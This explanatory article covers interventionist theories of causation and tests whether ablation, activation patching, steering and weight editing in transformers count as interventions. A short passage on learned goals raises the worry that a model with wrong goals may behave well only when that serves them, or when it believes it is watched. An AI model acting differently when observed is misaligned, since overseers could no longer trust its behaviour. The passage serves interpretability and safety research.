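# Interventionist accounts of causation and whether neural network internals satisfy their assumptions

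## Causal models and the insides of a neural network

Interventionist accounts of causation, a family of theories in philosophy, statistics and computer science, hold that one thing causes another if changing the first in the right way would change the second. The best-known versions come from the philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Researchers who study artificial neural networks have adopted much of the vocabulary because anyone who has a copy of a network can change any number in it. Whether such a change counts as an intervention on a cause, in the sense these theories require, depends a good deal on what the researcher believes they are changing.

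### Watching the needle and moving it

Falling air pressure makes a barometer's needle drop and often brings a storm, so someone who watches the needle can predict storms fairly well. But pushing the needle down with a finger doesn't bring a storm, because the finger, rather than the air pressure, now determines the reading.

Pearl's notation distinguishes observing a barometer reading from setting it. P(storm | reading = low) is the probability of a storm given that someone has observed a low reading, and it is higher than P(storm), the overall probability of a storm. P(storm | do(reading = low)) is the probability of a storm given that someone has set the reading low, and it equals P(storm).

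Moving a barometer's needle shows whether it causes storms only if its position is set independently of the air pressure. If the experimenter checks the pressure first and always moves the needle to match, the needle and the storms will still go together, even though the needle doesn't cause them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* suggests letting a randomizing device choose the position. An intervention is a change to one variable that can affect the outcome only through that variable and is independent of the outcome's other causes. Woodward breaks this down into four exact conditions.

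That definition is full of causal words, so it can't explain causation to someone who has no causal notions. Most interventionists accept this. They offer a way to use some causal knowledge (how the needle was moved and what else the mover affected) to find out about a causal relation that is still in doubt.

### Structural causal models

Pearl's version puts all this into equations. A structural causal model is a set of variables, each computed by its own equation from its direct causes. Some variables get their values from outside the model, and the usual word for these is exogenous. The rest are endogenous. For the barometer, with pressure in hectopascals and a crude rule for storms, three lines will do:

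- Pressure = whatever the weather supplies
- Reading = Pressure
- Storm = 1 if Pressure is below 1000, otherwise 0

Suppose the pressure is 1020. Pushing the needle to 980 corresponds to replacing the second equation with Reading = 980 and leaving the other two alone, so Storm stays at 0. Setting the pressure itself to 980 instead lowers the reading and changes Storm to 1. This procedure makes sense only if one equation can change while all the others stay the same, a property called modularity.

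A causal model keeps its equations separate because combining them can change what the model predicts when someone sets a variable, even if it still fits the same observations. The encyclopedia shows this algebraically, and a version with numbers makes it concrete. In one model, M = 2X and Y = X + 3M. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = 7X, so a rival model with M = 2X and Y = 7X gives the same M and Y for any X. The models differ only when someone sets M. If X is 1 and M is forced to 0, the first model gives Y = 1 and the second gives Y = 7. M is a cause of Y in the first model but not in the second.

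If X is what goes into a machine and Y is what comes out, these are two machines with identical behaviour and different insides.

### How a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. The model's software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, set out the standard picture. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds something to it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the rule for layer l is:

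h(l) = h(l−1) + attention output + MLP output

Each component adds its output to the vector, so the vector after the last layer equals the starting vector plus the sum of all the components' outputs.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several parallel attention heads, and each head computes three smaller vectors at every position, called the query, key and value. The match between one position's query and an earlier position's key (their dot product, scaled and normalized) determines how much of the earlier position's value the head copies to the later position. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, such as turning negative numbers into zeros, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector into a score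 for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

Weights are the entries of the network's matrices. Training sets them, and they stay fixed afterwards. Activations are the numbers that the network's units compute from the weights and a particular input, so they change with the prompt.

### One pass through the network is a causal model

A single run from input to output, a forward pass, already has the form of a structural causal model. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network as

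H1 = f1(X), H2 = f2(H1), Y = f3(H2)

where X is the input, H1 and H2 are layers of activations, and Y is the output. X is exogenous and everything else follows from it with no randomness at all. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, do the same for a full transformer. The prompt supplies the exogenous variables, and the activations and output scores are the endogenous ones. Arrows run from earlier layers to later ones, and never from a later token position back to an earlier one, so there are no loops. Chance comes in only after the pass, if the software draws the next token at random, and one more exogenous variable can represent the draw.

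McGrath and colleagues say that overwriting an activation and letting the rest of the pass run is identical to an intervention in a structural causal model. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) likewise treat the network's computation graph as its full causal graph by definition.

Neural networks give causal analysis an unusually strong starting point because the causal graph is the program itself. An epidemiologist has to infer the graph from data and can get it wrong. McGrath and colleagues point out that the experimenter knows every parameter of the model, can read every variable at once, and can run long chains of interventions quickly. They also note that, apart from the inputs and outputs, none of these variables has an obvious meaning, and it isn't clear which groupings of them are the right things to study. None of this implies that the network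 has learned a causal model *of the world*, and they explicitly decline to claim that it has.

The difference between observing a variable and setting it also applies to neural networks. A common research tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to read some property, such as whether a noun is plural, from the network's activations. Like someone watching a barometer, a researcher with an accurate probe has only observed a correlation. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond and reconstructing the word from the ripples. That might work with good enough apparatus, but it wouldn't show that the pond uses the word. To find out whether the network uses the information a probe detects, a researcher has to change that information.

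### Four kinds of edit

Researchers mostly do this in four ways. We can show how they differ by treating the earlier model, M = 2X and Y = X + 3M, as a small network. An input of X = 1 gives M = 2 and Y = 7.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting its activations to zero or to their average over many inputs. Setting M to 0 lowers Y from 7 to 1, but if M averages 6 across inputs, setting it to that average raises Y to 19. Removing a component can therefore mean different interventions, and Mueller and colleagues warn that the choice of replacement value strongly affects which components appear important.

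Activation patching, also known as an interchange intervention, replaces an activation in one run of a model with its value from another run. In Millière and Buckner's example, the researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and stores the activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is". The researcher then repeats the Germany run, replacing one component's activations with those stored from the France run. If the answer changes from "Berlin" to "Paris", that component carries information that the model uses in answering.

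Asiaee scores such experiments as (patched − unpatched) / (source − unpatched), limited to between 0 and 1, where each term is some measure of the output. In the toy network, an input of 5 gives M = 10 and Y = 35. Patching that M into the run with input 1 raises Y from 7 to 31, for a score of 24/28, or about 0.86. The score is below 1 because part of X's effect on Y doesn't go through M.

Steering adds a chosen vector to a layer's activations. A popular method is to subtract the average activations on examples of one behaviour from the average on examples of the opposite behaviour, then add some multiple of the difference while the model runs. Barez and colleagues describe a well-known case, a direction in activation space that can make a model more or less likely to refuse requests. In the toy network, adding 1 to M raises Y by 3 whatever the input. M still responds to X, whereas after ablation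 or patching it does not. In the terms of *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), ablation and patching are hard interventions, which replace a variable's equation with a constant, while steering is a soft intervention, which replaces it with a new equation that may still depend on other variables.

Weight editing changes the learned numbers in a network. Methods such as ROME and MEMIT find the MLP blocks that matter most when the model recalls a fact, such as that Honus Wagner played baseball, and then alter the weights there so that the model gives a different answer. In the causal model of a forward pass, weights are part of the equations, not variables. For an input of 1, changing the 2 in M = 2X to a 4 gives Y = 13, the same result as setting M to 4. But the edit also affects every later input.

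### Goals, and the level at which the question arises

All four edits can change what a model does, but people who work on AI safety often want specifically to change its goals. Training adjusts a language model's weights until its outputs score well, and nobody writes in a goal by hand. If training produces an internal state that directs the model's actions towards an outcome, that state is a learned goal.

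*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) gives a more careful definition. It counts an internal state as a goal if it forms before the action starts, can lead to different means in different circumstances, and lasts while the action is under way. The test cases are small, such as a coding model's intention to check next whether a word is a palindrome, and the instruction comes from the prompt. Such goals differ from a lasting aim that a model picked up in training, but the work shows that the notion of a goal can be made precise enough for experiments.

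Even if an edit fixes a system's behaviour, it matters whether the edit changed the system's goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, restate a standard worry that a system with the wrong goals may still behave well whenever behaving well serves those goals. An edit that only made such a system believe it was being watched would improve its behaviour without changing its goal.

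Their own experiments use a language model that moves through a grid towards a target square. They could decode a rough map of the grid from its activations, including the target's approximate location. If an edit shifted the target on that internal map, the agent would set off in a new direction. An onlooker might conclude that its goal had changed, when it was still pursuing the same target but had the location wrong.

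Interventionists require that a change to a cause be well defined, that it leave the other mechanisms as they are, and that the relation between cause and effect hold over a decent range of conditions. Mueller and colleagues note that a node in the causal graph of a neural network can be a single neuron, an attention head, a whole layer or some grouping of these. Whether the insides of a trained network meet the requirements may depend on which of these is chosen, and three levels matter most.

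Single activations are the lowest level. They meet the requirements more or less by construction, because each activation has its own line in the program and a researcher can overwrite it exactly. Geiger and colleagues grant that in this sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network. However, these facts explain very little to a human being.

A feature is a property that the network encodes, usually as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, so that many units help encode each feature and each unit helps encode many features. Networks probably encode more features than they have dimensions, which forces the directions to overlap. Explanations that people can use tend to refer to features. For example, when a model refuses a request, Mueller and colleagues want to know whether it did so because of a concept of toxicity or just because the request mentioned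 some demographic group, since a model of the first kind is much more likely to behave sensibly on new requests. But a feature has no line of its own in the program, and replacing the whole equation of one unit disturbs every feature that the unit helps encode. Geiger and colleagues had to extend the existing theory to cover quantities that overlap in this way.

A variable such as "the goal" is high-level, meaning that it is a function of many activations at once. The encoding that Sen Sharma and colleagues found comes from 122 attention heads spread over 28 of a model's 64 layers. Setting such a variable is harder than setting one activation because many combinations of activations can give it the same value. If a researcher decides only that two activations should sum to 10, they still have to pick the two numbers, and the rest of the network may respond differently to 5 and 5 than to 10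 and 0. With a goal, there are vastly more numbers to pick. A goal also guides action only together with beliefs and plans, so an edit meant for the goal can change behaviour by altering the beliefs or plans.

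## What counts as an intervention

A doctor who gives a drug to some patients and not to others has manipulated something, but the results show that the drug works only if the doctor went about it in the right way. Woodward's book *Making Things Happen* (2003) defines the right way using three variables. X is the supposed cause, Y is the supposed effect, and I is whatever changes X. Baumgartner, in *Interdefining Causation and Intervention*, quotes the definition in full. In slightly plainer words, I is an intervention variable for X with respect to Y if and only if:

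1. I causes X.
2. I acts as a switch, so that for some values of I, X stops depending on its other causes and depends only on I.
3. Every causal path from I to Y goes through X.
4. I is statistically independent of any cause of Y that acts along a path bypassing X.

Let I be what the doctor does, X whether the patient takes the drug, and Y whether the patient recovers. If the doctor hands out tablets and the patients throw them away, I doesn't cause X and the first condition fails. If the doctor only recommends the drug, the patients who feel worst may be the most eager to take it, so X still depends on its other causes and the second condition fails. The third condition fails if there is a placebo effect, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Patients then recover partly because they expect treatment by a doctor to help, and that route from I to Y doesn't go through the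 drug. The fourth condition fails if the doctor gives the drug mainly to young patients, who tend to recover anyway.

Breaking the third condition can hide a real cause as well as suggest a false one. *Metaphysics of Causation* gives the example of a computer whose power switch starts both the processor and a cooling system. Turning the computer on may leave its temperature unchanged, even though the processor heats it. Because the switch also affects temperature through the cooling system, using it is not an intervention on the processor's activity with respect to temperature. It might still be one with respect to what the computer prints, since the cooling doesn't affect that. This is why Woodward always defines an intervention for a pair of variables.

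None of the conditions requires a person to carry out the intervention. An illness that disables one region of a brain can be an intervention on that region, provided it does no other relevant damage.

### Total, direct and contributing causes

Woodward uses interventions to define three kinds of cause:

- X is a total cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability distribution.
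- X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables, if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its distribution while further interventions hold every other variable in the set fixed.
- X is a contributing cause of Y, relative to a set of variables, if and only if a chain of direct causes leads from X to Y and some intervention on X would change Y while every variable off that chain stays fixed.

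When a computer's cooling exactly offsets the heat from its processor, turning the computer on is a contributing cause of its temperature but not a total cause.

Whether one variable is a direct cause of another depends on which other variables are included. In Asiaee's small network, layer H1 feeds layer H2, which feeds the output. H1 is not a direct cause of the output because changing it makes no difference to the output when H2 is held fixed. If the variable set omits H2, H1 becomes a direct cause. In a transformer, each component adds its output to the residual stream, so an attention head in an early layer can be a direct cause of the final scores when the variables are the components' outputs.

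All three definitions refer to possible interventions, so it isn't obvious how they apply to a variable on which no intervention is possible. Baumgartner, in *The Logical Form of Interventionism*, finds two answers in Woodward's writing. On the 2003 account, "X causes Y" is false if nobody could intervene on X with respect to Y. By 2008, Woodward thought such a claim had no clear meaning. The difference doesn't matter for single activations, but it would matter for a model's goal if every way of changing the goal also changed something else that affects behaviour. The goal would then cause nothing on the earlier account, while on the later one it would be unclear what calling it a cause meant.

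The requirement may also be too strict. In *Direct Cause*, Eberhardt constructs a causal relation for which no intervention meets the usual standard, and concludes that every repair gives up something that makes interventionism attractive.

### Pearl's do-operator

Pearl defines an intervention by what it does to a model. Each variable in a structural causal model has an equation of the form

Xᵢ = Fᵢ(Paᵢ, Uᵢ)

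where Paᵢ stands for the variable's direct causes in the model (its "parents") and Uᵢ for everything that the model leaves out. As with the barometer's needle, do(Xᵢ = x) replaces this one equation with Xᵢ = x.

Suppose that half of a group of patients are young, and that doctors give a drug to 80% of the young patients and 20% of the old ones. Recovery depends on both age and the drug:

| | Recover with the drug | Recover without it |
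|---|---|---|
| Young patients | 90% | 80% |
| Old patients | 50% | 40% |

Someone who only observes the patients will see a recovery rate 34 percentage points higher among those who take the drug. Four fifths of the patients who take it are young, so 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% recover. Of those who don't take it, one fifth are young, so 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40% = 48% recover.

To find the effect of do(Drug = yes), we replace the equation that made treatment depend on age with Drug = yes. Everyone then takes the drug, half of them are young, and 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70% recover. Under do(Drug = no), 60% recover. The drug therefore raises recovery by 10 points, and the other 24 points of the observed difference between treated and untreated patients came from doctors treating young patients more often.

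Pearl calls P(Y | do(X = x)) the causal effect of X on Y, which here is the 70%. But most of those patients would have recovered without the drug, so Woodward prefers to define the effect as the difference between two settings of X in the same circumstances, which here is the 10 points.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another of Woodward's objections to Pearl's definition. Pearl requires an intervention on X to leave every other mechanism undisturbed, apparently including any mechanism by which X affects Y. If so, the definition of an intervention refers to the very relation that the intervention is supposed to reveal, a problem that Woodward's four conditions avoid.

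### Whole models and single pairs

Pearl and Woodward seldom disagree about a particular case, but their accounts have different starting points. According to Evans and Shrapnel's *The Two Sides of Interventionist Causation*, Pearl starts with constraints on a whole network of variables. One is the causal Markov condition, under which each variable is independent of everything it doesn't affect, given its direct causes. The other is faithfulness, the assumption that the variables have no further independences, such as those that arise when two causal routes cancel exactly. A researcher who accepts both can often work out what an intervention would do without performing it, which helps when the experiment would be unethical.

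Woodward starts with one pair of variables and a manipulation, and builds the larger structure link by link. Evans and Shrapnel compare this to exploring a dark room with a narrow spotlight, and Pearl's constraints to turning on the lights. They quote the philosopher Jenann Ismael on the advantage of Woodward's approach. Pearl's approach lets someone who knows the mechanisms say which changes are interventions, but Woodward wants to recognise an intervention *before* knowing much about the mechanisms, so that he can use it to find them.

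Pearl and Woodward also disagree about whether anything has to be able to carry out the change. Pearl's do-operator simply sets the variable, while Woodward wants the intervention to be possible, at least in the sense that we can use a good theory to describe it coherently and work out what would follow.

Evans and Shrapnel think neither approach is more basic. Woodward and the philosopher Daniel Hausman have tried to derive the causal Markov condition from assumptions about local interventions. One of these assumptions is that every correlation has a causal explanation. Evans and Shrapnel reply, plausibly, that this assumption is hard to tell apart from the Markov condition itself.

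Whether to start from Pearl's approach or Woodward's depends on which variables a researcher is studying in a neural network. Pearl's works well for activations, because the program supplies the whole causal graph. Nobody has such a graph for a model's features, let alone its goals and beliefs. For those, the researcher has a suspected cause and a way to manipulate it, and has to ask, as Woodward would, whether the manipulation was an intervention.

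### Is the definition circular?

Woodward defines causes and interventions in terms of each other. He argues that this isn't viciously circular, because recognising an intervention on X doesn't require knowing whether X causes Y. Baumgartner reports that most writers accept this, though Michael Strevens and Henk de Regt do not. Others would avoid the circle by imagining that a small miracle sets X. Woodward replies that without causal knowledge it is unclear where to put the miracle (*Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

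Baumgartner grants that the definitions are informative but raises a more practical problem. Under Woodward's definition, we need an intervention on I to establish that I causes X. We then need another intervention to establish that the first was one, and so on without end. Baumgartner concludes that experimenters must be relying on some other notion of cause, perhaps one they take as basic, as Pearl does.

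That may well be right as philosophy, but it should be much less of a worry for someone who edits a network, because they can read in the program that the instruction to overwrite an activation does so.

### Patching and steering against the four conditions

Let X be a single activation, or all of one layer's activations at one token position. Y is the model's output scores, and I is the code that writes a new value into X partway through a run.

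Patching meets all four conditions. It meets the first three because the code changes X, discards whatever the earlier layers computed for it, and writes nowhere else. It meets the fourth because the researcher can run the same prompt with and without the patch, so Y's other causes start out exactly the same. Doctors have to randomize over many patients instead, because no patient can both take a drug and not take it. Ablation meets the four conditions for the same reasons as patching.

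An edit can qualify as an intervention and still be uninformative. If X is the entire residual stream at some layer, at every token position, the later layers have no other input. The patched run must then produce the same output as the source run, which the researcher could have predicted without running it.

Steering is different. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) describes the usual method, which amounts to

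new h = h + αv

where h is the vector that the model has computed at some layer and position, v is the steering vector, and α sets the strength. Everything upstream still influences h, so the second condition fails. The other three generally hold. An exception is conditional steering, which adds the vector only for certain kinds of prompt. Across a collection of prompts, I then goes along with other causes of the output, much as the drug went along with youth, although comparing each prompt with its own unsteered run deals with that.

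*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes the basic operation of steering as replacing a layer's activation with a target activation, rather than as adding a vector. Whether this is a hard intervention depends on how the researcher picks the target. Using the same target for every prompt removes upstream influence on the activation, which makes the intervention hard, but that influence remains if the target is the current activation plus a vector.

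On any single prompt, adding a constant to a variable has the same effect as setting the variable to some fixed value, but that value can differ between prompts. In the toy network with M = 2X, an input of 1 gives M = 2, so adding 4 to M and setting M to 6 both result in M = 6. With an input of 5, adding 4 results in M = 14, while setting M to 6 still results in M = 6.

### What soft interventions can show

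A hard intervention cuts X off from its usual causes, while a soft one changes X without doing so. This distinction is older than its use on language models. *Interventions and Causal Inference* (Eberhardt and Scheines, 2006) calls hard interventions structural and soft ones parametric. In both, something with no causes inside the system acts directly on X and on nothing else. A hard intervention can set X at random, as when a coin flip determines who takes a drug.

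Their example is income and health. Assigning people incomes at random would be a hard intervention, but it would be very expensive, and cruel to people assigned too little to live on. Giving some people an extra $10,000 a year is a soft intervention. Their incomes still depend on their education and their parents' wealth, which may also affect health, so comparing rich people with poor people is as misleading as before. The researcher has to compare people who got the money with people who didn't. If a coin flip determines who gets it, and those who do become healthier than those who don't, then income affects health.

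Likewise, if steered and unsteered runs produce different outputs, the layer's activations affect the output. Steering doesn't strictly meet Woodward's definition, but *Metaphysics of Causation* notes that soft interventions are often enough to support a causal claim, and cites Woodward among those who think so.

Soft interventions even have an advantage over hard ones, because a hard intervention on X cuts X off from its causes, so the experiment can't reveal what they are. Eberhardt and Scheines prove that if N variables have no unmeasured common causes, a single experiment with simultaneous soft interventions is enough to find the whole causal structure. Simultaneous hard interventions can take up to log₂(N) + 1 experiments, or 11 for 1,024 variables. But soft interventions need more data, and they can fail when there are unmeasured common causes. The second problem hardly matters for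 activations, because the researcher can measure every one.

Neither kind of intervention shows that the edit resembles anything the network does by itself. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this on two language models. They gave each model ten worked examples of a task, such as English words with their Spanish translations, followed by a new word. In a shuffled version of the prompt, they kept the same words but mismatched the answers, so that "dog" might go with "gato" and "cat" with "perro". They then tried to restore the correct behaviour on the shuffled prompts.

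For comparison, Shih and colleagues copied in the last token's activations from the correct prompt at a chosen layer and every later layer. Copying them at the chosen layer alone achieved less than 2% of the gain from copying at all these layers, presumably because later layers still received information from the mismatched examples at other positions. Steering at the chosen layer achieved 54% of that gain in a Qwen model on changing verbs to the past tense, and 82% in a Llama model on translation. But the steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the typical difference between the two prompts' activations, and they had very little effect when shrunk to a natural size.

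So steering caused the models to answer correctly, but not by recreating the state that the correct prompt produces at that layer. This result comes from only two settings, which the researchers had picked because steering worked well there.

Steering can also recover less of a behaviour than patching. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) reports experiments with prompts based on either a grid or a ring. Patching the residual stream at one layer and position recovered nearly all of the target behaviour. Adding a single vector, the average difference between 1,000 grid prompts and 1,000 ring prompts, recovered only part of it. The paper attributes this to the average keeping only what the grid prompts have in common, whereas a patch carries over everything specific to one prompt.

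### When the prompts differ in several ways

A patch carries over so much that it can be hard to tell which part of it changed the answer. In the earlier example of the capitals, suppose the researcher patches in activations from "Paris is lovely in spring. The capital of France is", and the answer changes from "Berlin" to "Paris". If X is the layer's activations, this is a good intervention, and it shows that the activations affect the answer. The researcher probably wants to show that the model's representation of *the country* affects the answer. The patch can't show this, because the source prompt also mentions Paris, and the patch may have made the model repeat a recent word. As an intervention on the country, the patch breaks the third condition. Philosophers call such a manipulation fat-handed.

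As a precaution, researchers usually choose pairs of prompts that "differ in a controlled way" (*Negative Before Positive*, 2026). Shih and colleagues, for example, carefully match a correct prompt with a shuffled one that contains the same words and ends with the same query. Even so, only the correct prompt demonstrates translation and has examples that follow a consistent rule, and a patch could in principle carry over either property.

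It is safer to choose source prompts for which the rival explanations predict different answers. Shih and colleagues did this in another experiment. They trained a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one, including a single bit that depended on the order of the moves. They then gave the model the correct states up to some point, edited the activations at the token for the current bit without changing the token itself, and checked the model's prediction for the bit's next value. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time. After comparable edits in random directions, it did so only about 2% of the time.

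They also tried activations taken from a real run in which the model was in the other state. Those activations might also have contained that run's next answer, which the model could have copied. So they used source runs whose next answer was wrong for the move the model now faced. In one version, the model applied the current move to the new state in 80% of cases and gave the source run's answer in the other 20%.

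## Modularity: whether one mechanism can be changed alone

Shih and colleagues could make sense of their model's answers only because the later layers kept applying the same rules after the edit. Anyone who predicts the result of an intervention similarly assumes modularity, which means that replacing the equation for one variable leaves all the other equations unchanged.

Pearl builds modularity into the do-operator. Hausman and Woodward (2004) use a probabilistic version in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*. Roughly, if X doesn't cause Y, then intervening to set X should not change the probabilities of Y's values.

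### Why causal models need it

In the earlier example, doctors gave a drug mainly to young patients. The probabilities there are a product of three factors, one for each mechanism:

P(age, drug, recovery) = P(age) × P(drug | age) × P(recovery | age, drug)

*Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) represents a modular intervention as a change to one factor of such a product. Under do(Drug = yes), the middle factor becomes 1 for taking the drug and 0 for not taking it. The other two factors stay the same, which is how we got a recovery rate of 70%.

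Now suppose that treating everyone overworks the nurses, so that recovery among treated patients falls to 80% for the young and 40% for the old. The true overall rate is then 60%, but the model still predicts 70% because its recovery rates come from a hospital where only half the patients took the drug. Lange and Kording say that without modularity there is no do-calculus, Pearl's set of rules for working out the effects of interventions from observations.

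Modularity is distinct from the assumption that learning about one mechanism tells you nothing about the others. That assumption often fails harmlessly. For example, someone who finds an unfamiliar button on the wall of a dark room will guess that it works like a light switch, and will usually be right. Training adjusts all of a neural network's weights together, so learning about one of its mechanisms surely tells you something about the others too, but it may still be possible to replace them one at a time.

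### Replaceable equations and private causes

In *Modularity* (2001), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright says that modularity usually fails. She points out that people use the word for two different things.

When interventionists say that one mechanism can be changed alone, they sometimes mean that the equation for a variable X is replaceable. Another system could exist with all the same laws, except that the law for X gives it a fixed value. At other times they mean that X already has a private cause in the existing system, which can push X to any value in its range and affects no other variable directly. For a barometer, replaceability means that we could replace Reading = Pressure with Reading = 980. A private cause means that the equation was already Reading = Pressure + Finger, where Finger is the effect of a finger pushing the needle, which is usually 0 and varies independently of the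 weather.

Cartwright's argument concerns systems in which every effect is a weighted sum of its causes plus one term for a private cause, and these private terms vary independently. In such a system, a causal hypothesis is correct exactly when it predicts what happens when a researcher varies one private term and holds the others fixed. She calls these systems "epistemically convenient" because randomized experiments on them are easy, and she doubts that most systems are like this. Her only comment on replaceability is that she sees no grounds for assuming that the right alternative systems are always possible.

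### The toaster and the bomb

In Cartwright's toaster, heat makes a sensor expand until it touches a plate and completes a circuit. The circuit powers an electromagnet that attracts a catch, the catch releases a lever, and the moving lever pushes the toast rack and breaks the circuit. The lever's movement therefore causes the rack's movement. But a bolt joins the two, so while the toaster is intact, nothing can move the rack without moving the lever.

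Removing the bolt would stop the rack without affecting the circuit, but Cartwright does not accept that this makes the bolt the private cause. She thinks that view confuses the causes at work in a toaster with the facts that make it that kind of toaster. She also asks how the bolt is supposed to vary, since every toaster that matches the design has one. A real factory will produce some toasters without the bolt, but whatever went wrong in production may have caused other faults in the same toasters, so the bolt may not vary independently of the other parts.

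If every effect had its own separate cause, someone could always intervene on one link of a causal chain, so nobody could build a bomb that was impossible to defuse. Cartwright finds it strange that a theory of causation would rule out such a bomb. She also imagines a sealed device whose parts work only in a vacuum, so that nobody can reach one part without disturbing them all. Anyone who thinks all causal systems are modular has to say either that such a device is impossible or that nothing inside it causes anything, even if its parts pass other tests for causation, such as transferring energy.

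Cartwright credits the philosopher Arthur Fine with the suggestion that defenders of modularity have confused a convenient test for causation with causation itself. Her own guess is that they are engaged in wishful thinking, since causes would be easier to study if every system were modular. Experimenters can often do without private causes. To account for the placebo effect, for example, doctors give other patients a dummy pill rather than look for a way to administer the drug that doesn't affect patients' expectations. If the real pill raises recovery by 15 points and the dummy raises it by 5, the drug accounts for 10, provided that the two effects add. The experimenter measures c + A, where c is the effect through the drug and A is the effect by other routes. With a private cause, A is 0, but Cartwright points out that the experimenter needs to know A in any case, and 0 is just one of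 its possible values. Shih and colleagues used edits in random directions for comparison, which serve a similar purpose to the dummy pill.

### Replies to Cartwright

Cartwright reports Hausman's answer that the lever's movement is only part of the complete cause of the rack's movement. The complete cause also includes helpful conditions and the absence of disturbances. The rack and the circuit share the lever, but they are unlikely to share all their other causes. Cutting a wire, for example, would break the circuit without moving the lever. Cartwright replies that disturbances usually destroy the link between cause and effect, whereas a private cause has to work alongside the other causes and add to or subtract from their effects.

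In *Hunting Causes with Cartwright*, Pearl (2007) responds to a later book of hers by arguing that replacing an equation is an operation on symbols, which assumes nothing about what anyone can physically do. No law or educational campaign can stop people smoking, but scientists can still define the effect of smoking on cancer by imagining that something sets smoking directly. They can sometimes work out that effect from feasible experiments, such as restricting cigarette advertising.

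Cartwright's main example is a carburettor, the part of an engine that mixes fuel and air. Several of its laws depend on the shape of one chamber, so changing one law by reshaping the chamber changes the others. Cartwright thinks that good engineering tends to work like this, because a separate mechanism for every causal connection would waste space and materials. Pearl replies that we can overrule an equation without changing its parameters. Two falling objects have accelerations a₁ = g and a₂ = g, and nobody can change g for only one of them. But someone can catch the first object, which adds a force f, so that a₁ = g + f/m₁, where m₁ is the object's mass. If f = −g·m₁, then a₁ is 0, while a₂ is still g. Similarly, a mechanic could hold the flow of fuel constant by installing a regulator, without reshaping the chamber.

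*The Manipulated Mechanism* (Goodman-Wilson, 2011) defends modularity in biology and describes how Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley studied the giant nerve fibres of squid. When a nerve cell fires, voltage and current drive each other in feedback loops, which makes it hard to measure what either does alone. Hodgkin and Huxley broke the loops with a voltage clamp, a device that holds the voltage fixed.

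Pearl and Cartwright both seem to be right, but about different questions. Being able to replace a variable's equation on paper is enough to define that variable's effect, but claiming that a particular experiment changed only that variable requires showing that the experiment physically did what the replacement does on paper.

Hausman and Woodward also used modularity to try to derive the causal Markov condition, which limits how variables can be correlated once their direct causes are fixed. In *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition* (1999), they claimed that anyone who rejects the condition must also reject the view that people can use causes to manipulate effects. After Cartwright criticized the argument, they conceded that it had gaps and reworked it. In *From metaphysics to method* (2006), Cartwright still thought the proof was invalid.

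One difficulty is that their version of modularity covers only pairs of variables, while the Markov condition also covers groups. If Z is 1 when two coin tosses match and 0 when they don't, then Z is independent of each toss, but the two tosses together determine it. A stronger version of modularity can repair the proof, though it is doubtful that the repaired proof gives any new reason to accept the Markov condition. This difficulty does not affect single activations, because an activation's direct causes fully determine its value, which leaves no correlation to explain.

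### Overwriting a single activation

*MIB (2025)*, a benchmark for methods that look for meaningful variables inside language models, treats each dimension of a hidden vector as a variable in a causal model. These variables are replaceable in just the way Pearl needs. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write out a small network that includes these two units:

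H₁ = max(0, X₁ − X₂)
H₂ = max(0, X₂ − X₁)

A researcher can overwrite H₁ with 1 without changing the line of code that computes H₂ or any later line, even if later components partly compensate for the change. The same is true of any activation in any network, so the computation graph is modular by construction.

Pearl's theory implies that forcing a variable to take the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. Cartwright objects that real policies often violate this rule, because putting a policy in place can have side effects even if it only requires what would have happened anyway. But a neural network passes a simple check of the rule, since its output stays the same when a researcher patches an activation with its own value from the same run.

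H₁ and H₂ have no private causes until the researcher's code adds one for each. In the unedited network, both depend on the difference between X₁ and X₂, and no input makes both positive. Cartwright is suspicious of "switches" that are normally off, and asks why a switch like this should have a probability at all, let alone be independent of all the other switches. Here the researcher can give the switch for H₁ a probability, and make it independent of the others, by using a random number generator to choose half of the runs and overwriting H₁ in those.

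This requires access to the activations. For someone who can only send prompts, a language model is rather like the sealed vacuum device, because changing one word of the prompt can change nearly every later activation at once.

### Attention weights and normalized vectors

Some activations can't vary separately in any natural run. An attention head gives each position it can read a score s, and the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights (which are activations, despite the name):

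aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

The weights always sum to 1, so the head can't give one position more weight without giving the others less.

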